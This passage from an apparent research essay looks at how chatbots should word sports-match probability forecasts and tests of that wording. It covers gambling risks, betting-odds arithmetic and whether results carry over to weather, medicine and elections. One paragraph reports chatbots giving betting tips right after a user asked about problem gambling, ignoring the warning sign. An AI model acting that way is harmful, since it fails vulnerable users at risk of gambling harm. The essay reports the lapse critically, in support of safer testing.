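A less obvious advantage of sport is that teams announce their line-ups at a known time, shortly before the result. Researchers can give the model this important information or withhold it, which few other subjects allow with real events.

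### What could distort the results

Supporters tend to expect too much of their own team, and a league makes it possible to prove this for supporters as a group, because one team's win is another's loss. In most other subjects, it is hard to prove that a group is too optimistic, because everyone might do well. The 32 NFL teams play 17 games each, so they must average 8.5 wins (counting a tie as half a win). If supporters of every team expect ten wins on average, they are collectively too optimistic by an average of 1.5 wins per team, whatever the results. NFL fans do overestimate their own teams, and they underestimate teams they dislike.

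It would be better for researchers to include matches with teams the reader cares about as well as matches without them. Patients and voters also have strong hopes, so a wording that works only for neutral readers would be of limited use. However, the stake is less reliable for supporters, who may choose the bet on their own team out of loyalty.

People who know the odds already have a good forecast, so wording can influence them less. In the Olympic study, the forecasts moved people who rated themselves less expert by 5.9 points and the others by 4.1, although Wunderlich and colleagues didn't test that difference. Familiarity with betting also doesn't guarantee that people understand a forecast. *Prediction market visualizations, betting, and uncertainty* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found users who were unsure whether a number on a chart was a probability, a price, a forecast or a possible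 payout. It found only 11 such excerpts, which is too few to show how common the confusion is. Still, the experiment should recruit both experienced bettors and novices and report their results separately.

The sentence about missing information could make readers' own forecasts worse. In *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, Kelly found that people became worse at picking the winner of a game when they first predicted its details. The 19 experiments covered 10,895 people and 724 professional games. Tom Adams, in the statistics magazine Significance, describes an experiment in which self-declared basketball experts picked 65.2% of winners when they had to list their reasons and 70.4% when they went with their gut. The betting market's favourites won 78.1% of the same games. Specific knowledge may distract people from how good the teams have been overall. If a chatbot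 mentions that a striker may not play, readers might give this too much weight and move their own probabilities further from the market's.

The order of the matches also affects people's predictions. Bocconi University summarizes six experiments by Silverman and Barnea in which people picked more underdogs as they went through a series of predictions, even when they earned more for being accurate. Each reader should therefore see the matches in a random order.

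Language models' forecasts follow the market closely, whether or not they copy the odds. This doesn't affect comparisons of wordings, since every version contains the same forecast, but it is a problem for tests that withhold line-ups. Bookmakers react quickly to team news, so the latest odds would give a model much of the information in the line-ups. The researchers would have to give both runs the same odds, taken before the line-ups came out, and block web search.

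Low stakes are harder to fix, because a £2 prize may make people read carefully but can't reproduce the fear of a serious diagnosis. Raising the stakes would also make the experiment more like gambling.

### When a forecast leads to a bet

A user may take a 60% chance of winning as a reason to bet. At decimal odds of 1.6, a £1 bet with that chance returns 96p on average, so it loses money even if the forecast is exactly right. *Betting on Australian Rules Football* recommends teaching gamblers, especially young ones, that predicting games accurately is not the same as making money from them. Stanford IFDM's *The rise of sports betting* notes that bookmakers show the payout rather than the probability and their own cut. This makes the difference harder to see. According to the same article, trading on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket reached $61 billion in the first four months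 of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

Bets on more detailed outcomes are even riskier. *Live-odds gambling advertising and consumer protection* reports that when football fans gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, the totals averaged 103% to 112%, not far above the correct 100%. For exact scores, the totals averaged 279% to 306%. Suppose a score has a 10% chance and a fan overestimates it by a similar factor, at 29%. At decimal odds of 8, the fan expects to get back £2.32 on average from a £1 bet, but the true average return is 80p. A chatbot that offers a likely score along with its forecast may draw attention to the kind of bet whose chances people misjudge most.

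Overestimating the chance of winning is also one of the most important predictors of problem betting, according to *Determinants of problem sports betting among college students*. A probability close to the market's might correct that overestimate or give someone who already wants to bet a reason to. There is no direct evidence on which happens more often.

Chatbots have sometimes missed clear warning signs of a gambling problem. Tulane University's summary of a CNET article (2025) describes a reporter who asked ChatGPT and Gemini for betting advice, then about problem gambling, then for betting advice again. Both answered the last request with tips and didn't mention the earlier question. Newer models may do better, but this is one reason to test forecasts in whole conversations as well as single sentences.

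*House edge information and a volatility warning lead to reduced gambling expenditure* tested warnings on 2,433 American gamblers playing an online slot machine. People gambled slightly less when they read how much of each bet the house keeps, or that payout figures hold only in the long run, than when they saw the standard payout information. An experiment on match forecasts should exclude people with gambling problems, avoid links to bookmakers, and never let participants use their own money.

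### Medicine, weather and elections

Some findings about sport already have support from other subjects. People confuse the chance of winning with the expected margin in elections, basketball and draws from a jar of marbles. The tendency to pick more underdogs later in a series also appears with lotteries and weather forecasts.

Gaertig and Simmons also tested ranges in advice about Covid-19 deaths and other people's preferences, and people were again at least slightly more inclined to follow advice that included a range. The one experiment with the opposite result was about sport. Saying "I'm not sure" lowered ratings of human advisors on sport and also reduced agreement with an AI on medicine.

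Other results may not carry over even from one sport to the next. In the Olympic study, the forecasts moved estimates by 6.7 points in field hockey, 4.2 in football and 3.0 in handball. The gap between hockey and handball is about 3.5 times its standard error if answers varied equally in both sports, so it is unlikely to be luck, but it could come from differences between the people who answered. Results about probability words are also unlikely to carry over, because readers give "possible" a different number when the outcome is common or frightening, so a word they read as 30% for an underdog's win may suggest a different probability for a side effect.

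Experts' calibration also varies between fields. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American weather forecasters' probabilities of rain were very well calibrated. In a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, doctors greatly overestimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia. Weather forecasters state a probability every day and soon learn whether it rained, whereas doctors seldom write one down and may never hear what happened to the patient.

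Seeing frequent results does not by itself make people good forecasters. Fans see dozens of results a month, yet Adams cites research by Tina Kiesler and colleagues in which the people who knew most about college basketball were the worst at picking winners. The researchers found that these people relied too much on what they knew about particular teams and too little on past performance. Most fans also never check stated probabilities against a long series of results, as weather forecasters do.

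| | Football league | Rain | National election | Patient's prognosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New results | Dozens a week | Daily | Every few years | Often slow or never reported back |
| Outside benchmark | Betting odds | Official forecast | Polls and prediction markets | Often none |
| Reference class | Matches with similar odds | Days with similar weather | A few past elections | Depends on which facts about the patient count |
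| Can acting on the forecast change the result? | Hardly ever | No | Perhaps, through turnout | Yes, through treatment |

Elections don't provide frequent feedback on forecasts. Polling errors tend to affect many regions at once, so results from dozens of regions in a national election don't count as dozens of separate tests. After a wrong forecast, voters also have to wait years to see whether the forecaster has improved.

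Medicine often lacks an agreed reference class. The recovery rate may be 60% among people of a patient's age, 70% among people with the same test result and 50% among people with both the disease and a heart condition. Treatment also makes feedback harder to interpret, because a doctor who forecasts a high risk may then treat the patient and prevent the outcome. The missing information in a medical case may be a symptom that the patient hasn't mentioned, which a chatbot can ask about, whereas a football fan can't tell the chatbot about an injury that the club is hiding.

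I expect findings about how people read a number to carry over better than findings about trust or about what people do with the number. This is easiest to check with rain. Researchers could show the same readers the four wordings for a football match and for tomorrow's rain, with the official forecast as the benchmark and the latest radar data in place of the line-ups. For medicine, they could start with invented patients and known probabilities, such as those in the life tables behind LifeEval. If "I'm 60% sure" and "a 60% chance" affected readers differently for football than for rain, there would be little reason to apply the football result to a diagnosis.
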